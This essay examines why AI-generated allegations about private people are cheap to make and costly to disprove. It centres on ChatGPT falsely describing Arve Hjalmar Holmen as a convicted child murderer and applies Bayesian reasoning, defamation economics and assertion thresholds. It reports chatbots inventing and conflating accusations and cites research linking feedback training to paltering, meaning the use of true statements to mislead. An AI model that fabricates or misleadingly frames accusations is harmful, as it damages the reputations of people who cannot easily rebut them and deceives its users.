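# The unequal cost of making and disproving AI allegations about private lives

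## What an AI allegation is and who pays to disprove it

An AI allegation is a language model's statement, true or false, that a named or identifiable person did something wrong or shameful. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and they write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Generating an allegation takes seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. Disproving a false one can take the accused person months, and some people never manage it, because private conduct leaves few records.

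The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that in August 2024 a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said a court had convicted him of murdering both and of trying to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison, the maximum in Norway. None of this had happened. noyb (2025), the Vienna digital-rights group that represents Holmen, states in its complaint against OpenAI that nobody has ever accused him of a crime. He is a private person, meaning someone whose conduct public sources do not regularly report or record.

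The story correctly said that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and its age gap was close to the real one. It is unclear where these details came from. Holmen had run other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb conceded to the BBC that these could have influenced the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* adds that noyb released a screenshot rather than the whole conversation, and that the outlet could not reproduce the claim with five chatbots. noyb says that other accounts did reproduce it, but has shared no evidence. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a made-up story about a Norwegian family might be set there by chance, but it is less likely to match the number and sex of his children. The answer was false wherever the details came from, but their source affects how many other people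 could have received it.

noyb filed the complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. The legal basis is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which obliges companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, until its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the processing of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output, and it suggested a fine.

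In late November 2026, twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission now in the lead and no log entry later than June 2025. An earlier complaint, from April 2024, about a public figure's wrong date of birth was also pending in October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Regulators have been slow with ChatGPT in general. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), by March 2026 they had reached one final GDPR decision about its launch period, a €15 million fine in Italy, which a Rome court annulled that month. Lawyers also disagree about whether the law applies at all. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data depends on whether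 it appears fictional or factual. The answer about Holmen, which gives ages, a date and a prison term, appears factual.

### Two costs and the people who bear them

The production cost of an allegation is the money, time and risk it takes to make it. The disproof cost, also called the falsification cost, is what it takes to show the people who heard the allegation that it is false.

Producing the allegation against Holmen took a five-word question. OpenAI paid for the computation and faces a legal risk, though it has not yet been penalised in this case. A neighbour who spread the same story would at least have had to invent it and risk his own reputation.

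The work of disproving the allegation fell to Holmen. He complained to OpenAI and, according to noyb, got a template answer. He then needed a legal organisation, a seven-page complaint and regulators in two countries. His was one of the easier allegations to disprove, because his sons are alive and a double child murder in Norway would have left a court file and a great deal of press coverage. If the allegation had instead been that he struck his wife one evening in 2014, no archive would have settled it, and his wife's denial would not have convinced everyone.

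The definition of disproof cost includes the people who heard the allegation, but Holmen could not see who they were because chatbots answer in private conversations. Nothing on record shows that anyone else had read the answer before he made it public, and the complaint describes harm that could follow if the story leaked in his home town. He had to repeat the story to contest it, and news organisations then printed his name beside an accusation of child murder. In noyb's public statement on the case, *AI hallucinations* (2025), he said, "Some think that 'there is no smoke without fire'."

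OpenAI did do some work that helped him. It gave ChatGPT the ability to search the web when someone asks about a person, and the chatbot stopped repeating the murder story. Holmen still cannot confirm that the false material is gone from the model itself. noyb argues that OpenAI by default uses ChatGPT conversations for training and does not comply with people's right to see what data it holds on them. If so, Holmen cannot do part of the disproof himself, because only OpenAI has the access it requires.

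A landlord can look up an applicant in ChatGPT, read that he killed his children and pick another tenant, all in a few seconds. The applicant loses the flat and may never learn why. The landlord also loses if the man would have been a good tenant, but he will not notice. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. noyb's lawyers call this legally insufficient. The notice also leaves the checking to a reader who has little at stake. If he does check, he will find no report of a murder and must decide for himself what that means.

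### Four kinds of accusatory output

Accusatory outputs differ in where the accusation comes from, and the difference matters for how a person can answer them.

- *Invention.* The model generates an act that no source reports, as ChatGPT apparently did with Holmen.
- *Conflation.* The model joins true details about one person to the acts of another, or reverses a person's role in an event: Microsoft's Copilot presented the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on, as The Decoder notes.
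- *Repetition of a real but unproven allegation.* In an invented example, a model states as fact that a dentist bills for work he never did, when the only source is one former patient's angry review.
- *Inference of a private trait from weak cues.* In another invented example, a user mentions a colleague's late mornings and her jokes about wine, and the model answers that she is probably an alcoholic.

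Conflation is often the easiest to disprove, because a real source explains the mistake. Bernklau can point to his own articles. The dentist has a harder task, since a patient did accuse him and he can't truthfully deny the whole story. He has to explain that the accusation was made but that this doesn't make it true, and many readers will not follow the distinction. The colleague has no specific event, date or place to rebut. When the allegation is an invention, the accused person can usually show only that searches find nothing, and it can be hard to tell from the outside that it is an invention. The Holmen answer counts as one because noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between his name and any murder case, though it would be difficult to rule out an unknown source or a garbled memory of another family's tragedy.

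### Brandolini's adage and Frankfurt's bullshit

People who write about this imbalance often cite Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer. In January 2013, after watching a political talk show, he posted that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had already complained in 1845 that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show what it left out.

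Brandolini's adage is an observation he made without data behind the factor of ten, and the ratio varies. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, said he spent three days checking a video that had taken its maker fifteen minutes. Research on fact-checking has since measured some of this work. The adage is about effort in general, and it fits claims such as the one that vaccines cause autism. Refuting such claims is slow and expensive, but researchers can collect the data. Claims about private lives add a second difficulty, the lack of records. If nobody else was in the room, no amount of effort will produce a witness.

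The word "bullshit" has a more exact sense in philosophy, which helps explain why it takes so little effort to produce. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt (1986) identified its essence as an "indifference to how things really are". A liar must think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it, and he needs craft to fit his falsehood among the truths around it. The bullshitter skips this work because he has no central interest in whether his statements are true. He can fake the context too, and the Holmen answer has plenty of context, including the pond, the shock to the nation, and a closing remark about mental health and family dynamics. Frankfurt also held that bullshit need not be false, because its fault lies in how it was made. By that standard, an accusation without grounds is defective even when it happens to be correct.

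Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable when someone has to talk about a subject he does not know, which is close to the position of a chatbot asked about a stranger. But Frankfurt's bullshitter hides what he is up to, and it is doubtful that a language model has any purpose to hide. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, so a model could produce the soft kind without having motives.

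The same paper introduces a Bullshit Index, a measure of a model's indifference to truth. The index tends to be higher after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. This training was also associated with more paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Other studies have found that such training reduces outright falsehoods, including common misconceptions. Both findings can be true, since an accusation made up of true details can still leave a reader believing something false about a person. That person would find it harder to object to than an outright falsehood.

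### How a model writes a sentence it has no source for

Developers first train a language model by adjusting it, step by step, to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in this text aren't labeled as true or false. The model learns whatever patterns the text contains. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur on millions of pages, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

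The wording of the Holmen answer suggests how the same thing can happen to a whole biography, though this is a reconstruction, since nobody has published a trace of the computation. The question "Who is …?" mostly occurs in text about people who are known for something. The name looks Norwegian. Once the model has written that he "gained attention due to", some event has to follow, and for a man with no public career a tragedy is one of the likelier ones. News reports of family tragedies give ages, a place, a month and a prison sentence, so the answer does too. Each word is plausible after the ones before it, and the process doesn't require a record of the event.

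Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that even if every statement in the training text were true, the training objective would still lead a model to produce errors. To generate only valid statements, a model would in effect have to distinguish them from invalid ones, and it often has no basis for doing so with arbitrary facts about individuals. Their analysis also covers models that search for documents before answering. A search can supply the missing source, as it did for Holmen, but for most private people there is little to find.

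A model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that testing discourages this, because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random earns a point about once in 365 tries, which is better than never earning one, so a model tuned to score well learns to guess. A false accusation on such a test gets the same zero as "I don't know".

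Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Of the claims to which a calibrated model assigns 90% confidence, nine in ten are true. Calibration is useful but does not prevent errors. A model that gives each day of the year an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks reliable enough information. If ChatGPT had abstained, Holmen would have read that it had no reliable information about him.

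Refusal means declining a request because of a rule about its content, whatever the model knows. To a user, it can look the same as declining for lack of knowledge. Companies sometimes block an answer this way when they cannot correct the underlying error. In the dispute over the wrong date of birth, noyb reports, OpenAI argued that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. A rule against discussing crimes by named people would have prevented the false murder story about Holmen and his sons, but it would also stop a model from naming a man whom a Norwegian court had convicted of such a murder.

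## What an allegation proves, and what a missing record proves

Suppose a landlord reads in a ChatGPT answer that an applicant murdered his own sons, then searches for a news report and finds none. The landlord has two pieces of evidence, the chatbot's answer and the empty search. The weight of each depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

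### How much an empty search counts

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. In its odds form it takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

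For an empty search, the ratio depends mostly on coverage, the chance that an event of this kind would have left a findable record if it had happened. Call it c. If the claim is true, a search that finds everything findable will still come up empty with probability 1 − c. Now let f be the chance that the search turns up a record of the event although it never happened. Such records exist. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush in December 2012, when he was alive. If the claim is false, the search comes up empty with probability 1 − f, so the likelihood ratio of an empty search is

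(1 − c) / (1 − f)

This ratio is below 1 only if c is larger than f. A failed search therefore counts against a claim only to the extent that a record would exist if the claim were true. When f is close to zero, the ratio is roughly 1 − c, so a failed search divides the odds of the claim by ten if coverage is 90%, but reduces them by only a tenth if coverage is 10%.

Suppose a claim of misconduct has a 5% chance of being true before anyone searches. The table compares a senator, whom reporters and political opponents watch closely, with a private person. All values are illustrative.

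| | Senator | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no record if the claim is true | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance of no record if the claim is false | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Likelihood ratio of an empty search | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the claim after an empty search | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Probability of the claim if the search finds a record | 83% | 84% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 such claims about senators, 5,000 are true, and searches find no record for 500 of those. They also find no record for 94,050 of the false claims, so about 0.5% of the 94,550 claims without a record are true. Of the same number of claims about private people, 99,405 have no record, and 4,500 of those, or 4.5%, are true.

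The last row is almost the same for both people. A search about a private person can do a lot to incriminate him and very little to clear him. The philosopher Elliott Sober found the same asymmetry in the fossil record. A fossil intermediate between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is only very weak evidence against a shared ancestor, because few organisms fossilise and palaeontologists have found only some of those that did. On this view, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule but nearly right for a private person. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, used the slogan against critics of the Iraq war when nobody could find weapons of mass destruction. They are inclined to think he was not entitled to it.

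Searching more archives is of limited help. Ten independent searches, each with the private person's ratio of 0.90, would lower the 5% probability to 1.8%. But the searches are not independent, because if nobody wrote the event down, none of the archives will have a record of it. A single search would need coverage of about 81% to lower the probability from 5% to 1%.

Coverage depends on the alleged act as well as the person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private person, but coverage would have been close to 100% for the double murder in ChatGPT's story about him.

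Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes that the weight of missing evidence depends on how strongly one expected to find it. He argues that scientists who study the distant past use absences as evidence even though they seldom expect to find much. He thinks the practice is justified because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. For a private person, this would mean asking what traces the alleged act should have left, such as a hospital visit or a complaint to an employer, and then looking for them. This is good advice for an investigator who has a month to look, and what she finds may change the odds a great deal, but the probability that the claim is true stays at 4.5% until she has looked.

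### When silence supports a belief

People seldom calculate likelihood ratios, but they often infer that something didn't happen because they haven't heard about it. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, discusses this reasoning in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), and in a column for the Illinois Times he calls it the "no news shortcut". Someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed can conclude that it is still standing. But Goldberg also describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but news outlets had given the decline little attention.

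Pedersen and Kallestrup list Goldberg's five conditions for the shortcut. There must be a source that deals with matters of this kind, and it must cover them reliably. Enough time must have passed for the source to discover and report the event. The person must have heard no report of it, and must be someone a report would have reached. Pedersen and Kallestrup also accept the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that the evidence spread beyond whoever first picked it up.

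Fact-checkers rely on the shortcut when these conditions hold. A May 2025 Facebook post claimed that the American football player Jared Goff had turned down a $270 million offer from Elon Musk at a public charity event. Lead Stories' *Jared Goff Did NOT Turn Down $270 Million From Elon Musk* (2025) rejects the story, and a main reason it gives is that the outlet found no record of such an incident. This is a good argument because reporters follow both men, and an offer of that size at a public event would have been news within hours.

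If someone claims that a man struck his wife one evening in 2014, no reporter will have been covering his household. If his wife called the police, an officer may have made a note, but it stayed in a police file and so fails Gelfert's requirement. The passing of time does little to help because nobody is investigating. Even events that a local paper would once have printed may now go unreported, because there are far fewer local news outlets, and Goldberg warns that many people still assume the old level of coverage. A chatbot with a search tool also has trouble meeting the last of the five conditions, because the tool may never find a report that sits in a paper archive or behind a paywall.

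Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, uses Goldberg's idea to defend lay people's trust in scientists, but within limits. If a video gave a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, he could not dismiss it on the grounds that he would have heard if expert opinion had changed, because the press would not hurry to report that. Levy holds that coverage still protects the beliefs that matter most, those about the broad outlines of science that guide public policy and people's decisions. Coverage does not match importance in this way for allegations about private life. No newspaper is looking into whether a man hit his wife, though the answer matters enormously to both of them.

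Levy adds that coverage is a fact about the world that a person can get wrong without noticing. People may feel equally sure whether they reason well or badly from a missing record. A landlord who finds nothing about an applicant cannot easily tell whether he has searched a place where the event would have appeared.

### Claims with a date and claims without one

An accused person can sometimes offer stronger evidence than a missing record by proving that he was somewhere else. This works only if the allegation specifies when the act took place.

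Suppose the allegation names an evening, and its prior probability is again 5%. Say that an innocent man has a 30% chance of proving where he was, through a boarding pass or a hospital record, and that a guilty man has a 1% chance of producing equally good proof, by forgery or by someone's mistake. An alibi then has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 30 and cuts the probability from 5% to about 0.2%. Now suppose the allegation is only that he "once" did it, on one of a thousand equally likely evenings. If he can account fully for 200 of them, the probability falls from 5% to 4%. To lower it as much as the single alibi did, he would have to account for about 967 evenings.

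Strangers can also test a claim that specifies a time, which they cannot do with a claim like "he once hit her". *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech* (Hemel, 2019) describes an American murder case in which the prosecution's timeline required a fast journey from Atlanta airport. The defence lawyer offered a million dollars to anyone who could show that the journey was possible. A law student tested this by travelling to Atlanta and filming himself making the journey within the 28 minutes allowed. A federal appeals court ruled that the offer was hyperbole and that the lawyer did not have to pay.

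The invented details in the answer about Holmen therefore helped him, because they gave him something to rebut. But details also make a story more convincing to many readers, although each one can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. And if an alibi disproves the date, the accuser can say "Perhaps it wasn't that evening," leaving a claim with no date, which no alibi can disprove.

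### Arguments from ignorance, closed worlds and open worlds

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Accusers have used the second form. In February 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy told the US Senate that there was nothing in the files to disprove the Communist connections of a government employee he suspected. Under Bayes' rule, the lack of disproof was almost no evidence against the man, because a government file would rarely contain proof that an innocent man was not a Communist.

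The first version is sometimes sound. According to *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, the mainstream view accepts it when we would know the claim was true if it were true, which is close to Goldberg's condition. The paper argues that some arguments from ignorance are good even when this condition fails. The presumption of innocence may be an example, since it gives a court a reason to treat an unconvicted person as innocent even when guilt might have gone undiscovered. But the presumption only governs how the court treats him and doesn't change the probability that he committed the act.

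*Arguing from Ignorance* gives two conditions for a sound argument from ignorance, an extensive search and a closed-world assumption. The second term comes from database theory, where it means assuming that a database contains every true statement of a certain kind, so that any such statement missing from it is false. For example, if an airline's timetable lists no Tuesday flight from Oslo to Trondheim, the airline has no such flight. Under an open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown. If a family tree shows no children for a great-aunt, she may have had children whom nobody has filled in.

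The web is complete enough on only a few subjects for a missing record to be good evidence that something is false. An official register of licensed dentists is complete, or nearly so, and a man who is missing from it probably has no licence. There is no such register of dentists' dishonest bills. When a chatbot searches for misconduct by a named dentist, finds nothing and answers "He has never cheated a patient", it makes the closed-world assumption that anything unrecorded is false. The open-world answer, "I found no report that he cheated a patient", is true whatever he did. Many readers will take the two sentences to mean the same thing, so even the careful answer can leave them believing that he never cheated a patient.

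The closed-world reading, which treats a missing record as proof that something didn't happen, clears some guilty people. It can also hurt innocent people when the missing record would have helped them. If a model finds no record of a degree that a job applicant lists and concludes that she invented it, it has accused her of fraud because of a gap in its index.

A private life can become a closed world, where a missing record is evidence that something didn't happen, if someone pays for a serious search. The logician Irving Copi wrote in 1953 that we learn something about a man when a serious FBI investigation finds no evidence that he is a Communist. Agents can fill gaps in the public record by interviewing his neighbours and employers. But this costs far more than making the allegation, and the man may not want his neighbours to hear what the agents are asking.

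### What a model's allegation is worth

The landlord's other piece of evidence is the allegation itself. An accusation is evidence against someone only if it would have been less likely had they been innocent, though people who hear one tend to assume that something must have prompted it. If a model is equally likely to produce the allegation whether it is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the allegation proves nothing, however detailed it is. A claim that had a 5% chance of being true before the model wrote it still has a 5% chance afterwards.

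A model did not see what happened in anyone's kitchen. Its only contact with the event is through records, either in its training text or in pages that it finds by searching, so coverage limits what its allegations can be worth. Let r be the chance that the model makes the allegation when a record of the act exists, and g the chance that it makes the same allegation when there is no record. Then:

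chance of the allegation if it is true = c × r + (1 − c) × g

chance of the allegation if it is false = f × r + (1 − f) × g

The coverage figures in the table give a likelihood ratio of about 26 for the senator if the model repeats an existing record 80% of the time and invents the allegation 2% of the time. The allegation then raises the probability from 5% to 58%. For the private person, the ratio is 4.7 and the probability rises to 20%. If the model instead invents the allegation 20% of the time (g = 20%), the private person's ratio drops to 1.3 and the probability reaches only 6%. If nobody would have recorded the act even if it happened, c is no larger than f, and the allegation does not raise the probability, even when it comes from a model that rarely invents anything.

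The first two results come from the same model with the same settings. A user who checks a chatbot's statements about politicians and finds most of them correct learns little about how far to trust its statements about his neighbour.

When a model infers a trait from weak cues, such as the colleague's joke about wine, those cues may be slight evidence of the trait. But the user who supplied them already has that evidence, and the model's statement adds none.

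The allegation is evidence for the landlord only if the model was passing on a record. If a thorough search shows that there is no record, the model must have produced the allegation without one, which by assumption it does equally often for the guilty and the innocent, so the allegation is no longer evidence of guilt. In the private person's case, the allegation raised the probability of guilt from 5% to 20%, and the empty search brings it back down to 4.5%. An empty search can therefore be very good evidence that a chatbot had no grounds for accusing a private person, even though it is nearly useless for showing that he did not do it. People who wanted to know whether he did it may not be satisfied.

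The calculation assumes that the search covers everything the model was trained on. The training data may include a forum post that has since been deleted, and the accused person cannot check whether it does.

### What an accusation costs the accuser

A human accuser who was present is in a different position because she knows whether the act happened, so her decision to speak can depend on it. Suppose one in ten people who suffered a certain wrong accuse the person who did it, and an innocent person has a one in a thousand chance of facing the same accusation. The likelihood ratio is 100, so an accusation raises a 5% probability of guilt to 84%. Nine in ten victims stay silent in this example, so silence is weak evidence of innocence, but an accusation is still strong evidence of guilt.

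Tuerkheimer (2022), a law professor, argues that real accusers often stay silent because they expect a "credibility discount", meaning unwarranted distrust and blame, and that this keeps most accusations of abuse from surfacing. Those who do speak can be sued. The Intercept (2023) reports the case of a woman earning $11 an hour who accused a man in a Facebook post. He threatened almost immediately to sue her for defamation. She refused to take the post down, and he sued less than three weeks later, demanding $25,000. She had to look for a lawyer among the people who had commented on the post.

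Economists have a theory of how the cost of making a statement affects whether people believe it. They call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing and the hearer cannot verify it. *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (Hemel and Porat, 2019) applies the theory to defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. The law has a well-known chilling effect because it frightens some people out of speaking. Hemel and Porat argue that it also has a "warming effect" because it increases the credibility of the statements people still make.

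Hemel explains the mechanism by comparing accusations to used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and bad cars come to dominate the market. A warranty solves this because offering one is expensive for someone selling a bad car. Liability for defamation works like a warranty on an accusation. Suppose someone with a grudge would gain B from a false accusation and expects to pay damages D with probability q. He keeps quiet if q × D is more than B. An honest accuser faces the same damages with a lower probability, because a competent court is less likely to rule against her. The threat of damages therefore deters a larger share of false accusations than of true ones, which raises the likelihood ratio of those still made. When accusers risk nothing, false accusations are not filtered out, and an audience should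 discount what it hears.

The cost of making an allegation makes it more credible only if that cost falls more heavily on liars. The woman in the Intercept's report needed a lawyer from the day the man sued her, whether or not she had told the truth, and a rich liar could have paid for one more easily. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* finds that strict defamation law makes speech unreliable by deterring truthful criticism, while lax law does so by letting frivolous claims through. Moderate law is usually best, and much depends on how well courts can distinguish truthful claims from frivolous ones.

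Scholars also disagree about whether greater credibility is a good thing. Arbel and Mungan (2019), in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, start from the same mechanism and stress its harm to victims. They argue that under strict law fewer people tell lies, but audiences believe the remaining lies more readily, so those lies do more harm. Hemel and Porat accept that this can happen, but put more weight on the benefit to honest speakers.

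A chatbot's allegation is close to pure cheap talk. The model has no reputation among the neighbours, and it does not weigh the risk of damages against a grudge. The developer does face legal risk, and just as liability gives publishers a reason to check more, fear of lawsuits might lead a developer to train its model to invent less. That would lower g and make the average allegation more reliable. Each allegation would still take no effort to produce, and a reader could not infer from it that anyone had been willing to stand behind it.

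### Whether audiences discount cheap accusations

Under the theory, hearers should discount such accusations. *The Credibility Effect* (Arbel 2022) tested whether they do, using 200 Americans. Half read that in an imaginary state people who made false accusations were likely to be sued and to pay substantial damages, and the other half read that this was unlikely. All of them then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely four accusations against invented people were to be true. The accusations appeared one each in a newspaper, a social media post, a television report and a blog. The newspaper accused an accountant, Miranda Dewey, of embezzlement without giving any evidence.

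The threat of lawsuits raised belief in all four. The average rating was 10.4 points higher under effective law, an increase of 19%. The newspaper's rating rose from 62.7 to 73.5, and the blog's from 50.9 to 61.1. Some participants gave the same reasoning as the theory, writing that a newspaper would not take the risk without checking first.

The ratings under weak law matter more for chatbots. Participants had just read that liars would probably get away with it, yet their average belief was still above 50 for all four accusations. Few people would guess, before reading anything, that a randomly chosen accountant was probably an embezzler. So the participants discounted accusations that carried little risk for a liar, but nowhere near enough. Some of them chose 50 to mean that they had no idea, and one wrote that it was a toss-up without more information, so the average is a poor measure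 of firm belief. Their answers also show how an unsupported accusation can move people from presuming a stranger is honest to thinking guilt is as likely as innocence.

Participants in the experiment learned about the law just before giving their ratings, which may have exaggerated the effect. In a second study, Arbel asked 200 people in the United States and Britain for their ratings first, and then how likely the accused would be to win a lawsuit if the story were false. Participants found accusations more believable when they thought them easier to sue over. This fits the theory, but a specific, factual-sounding accusation may seem both more believable and easier to sue over, without one belief causing the other.

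Arbel also found that when the law was strict, people thought worse of an accused person who did not sue. They treated the missing lawsuit as evidence because they assumed an innocent person would have gone to court. That assumption is wrong for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, and in that case the missing lawsuit is about as informative as a search that finds nothing about a private person.

All this applies to hearers who knew where an accusation came from and what it took to make. A chatbot's reader often knows neither. A murder conviction that the model made up reads as fluently as one it took from a court report, so he can only give both some average level of trust. If he based that level on answers about famous people, it will be too high for answers about his neighbour. When he tells someone else that a man down the road killed his children, she knows even less about the story's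 origin. She reasonably gives it the weight of a human accusation, because he would be embarrassed to be wrong, but he has no knowledge of the facts.

### The liar's dividend

If audiences learned to discount accusations that are easy to make, guilty people would benefit too. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. The more fakes there are, the easier it becomes to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

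In the earlier example, one in ten victims made an accusation, and an innocent person had a one in a thousand chance of facing one. Suppose that machines now also produce written accusations, and that these add one percentage point to the chance of an accusation whether or not the person is guilty. The chances become 11% and 1.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 10. By Bayes' rule, a hearer who cannot tell the two sources apart should now raise his estimate of the probability of guilt from 5% to only 34%, rather than 84%. The woman who truthfully accuses her former husband now provides much weaker evidence because of statements about other people.

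In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of scandals, and some then saw the politician's false denial. The denial raised support for the politician when the report was text, but had little or no effect when it was video. It worked better than an apology or silence. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

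Politicians have supporters who want to believe them, while an accused husband or dentist may have only a few friends, so the effect may not be the same size for him. But the denials worked in text, which is the format chatbots produce. The fact-check is harder to apply to private life. Anyone can look for the court file when a man with a real conviction says that a chatbot made it up. But if a woman writes that her husband beat her and he answers that the post looks AI-written, a fact-checker may have no record to consult.

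## How sure a model should be before it makes an allegation

Even when evidence shows how likely an allegation is to be true, someone still has to decide whether that is likely enough to state it as fact. Suppose a model finds an old complaint about a dentist and estimates an 84% chance that he billed for work he never did. It can state the allegation as fact or abstain. The better choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

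### The assertion threshold

The model can state an allegation that is false, which costs L, or withhold one that is true, which costs B, the benefit of knowing it. If p is the probability that the allegation is true, then:

expected cost of stating it = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of withholding it = p × B

Stating it is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which happens when

p > L / (L + B)

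The right-hand side is the assertion threshold, which depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If making one false allegation is as bad as withholding ten true ones, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

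The value of L depends on whose harms are counted. If a landlord thinks that accepting a dangerous tenant would be ten times worse than turning away a good one, his own threshold is 1/11, so he would want to hear any allegation with more than about a 9% chance of being true. But a false allegation would harm the applicant far more than the landlord. A model that counted only the harm to its user would accuse people on very weak evidence.

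### Chow's rule and exam scoring

Engineers worked out this kind of rule long before chatbots. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. A letter-sorting machine, for example, might pass an unclear postcode to a clerk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises a version that weighs losses, in which the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from rejecting.

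In Chow's version, rejecting always carries the same loss, while withholding an allegation carries a loss of B only if the allegation is true. The two problems still have the same solution. Adding (1 − p) × B to both expected losses doesn't change which is smaller, and it makes them (1 − p) × (L + B) for stating the allegation and B for withholding it. This is Chow's problem with a loss of L + B for an error and B for a rejection.

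Kalai and colleagues, who argue that ordinary tests teach models to guess, propose a scoring system with the same structure. Each test question would state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can therefore expect this many points from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats "I don't know" only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 75% (their 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for a target of 90%. If B is 1 and L is the penalty, the assertion threshold equals the target. Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

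Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For testing, they accept somewhat arbitrary confidence targets, provided the model is told what they are. But a chatbot answering questions about real people needs a threshold related to the harm, which depends partly on how hard an allegation is to disprove.

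### What disproof cost adds

A simple model can illustrate this. Let H be the harm that a false allegation does if nobody corrects it, u the share of that harm that a correction can be expected to undo, and K the cost to the accused person of attempting disproof. Then:

L = H × (1 − u) + K

The table uses B as its unit and sets H at 20 and K at 2. These numbers are invented, although experiments on corrected accusations give some idea of u.

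| Share of harm undone (u) | Cost of a false allegation (L) | Assertion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |

The rise from 80% to 95% is larger than it looks, because a model that may make one false allegation for every four true ones at 80% may make only one for every twenty at 95%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests chatbots that search a set of documents before answering, also sets the penalty for an error at 4 and describes the resulting 80% threshold as right for a knowledge-base assistant. In this illustration, even an accusation that is easy to correct needs as much confidence as an answer from such an assistant.

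The difference matters for the senator and the private person compared earlier. Both started at a 5% probability of misconduct, and a search that found a record raised it to 83% for the senator and 84% for the private person. Suppose a correction would undo 90% of the harm to the senator, because reporters would print it, but only 10% of the harm to the private person. The model could then state the allegation about the senator as fact, but not the one about the private person, although the evidence against them is about equally strong. A model needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76 to get from 5% to 80%, and about 380 to get from 5% to 95%.

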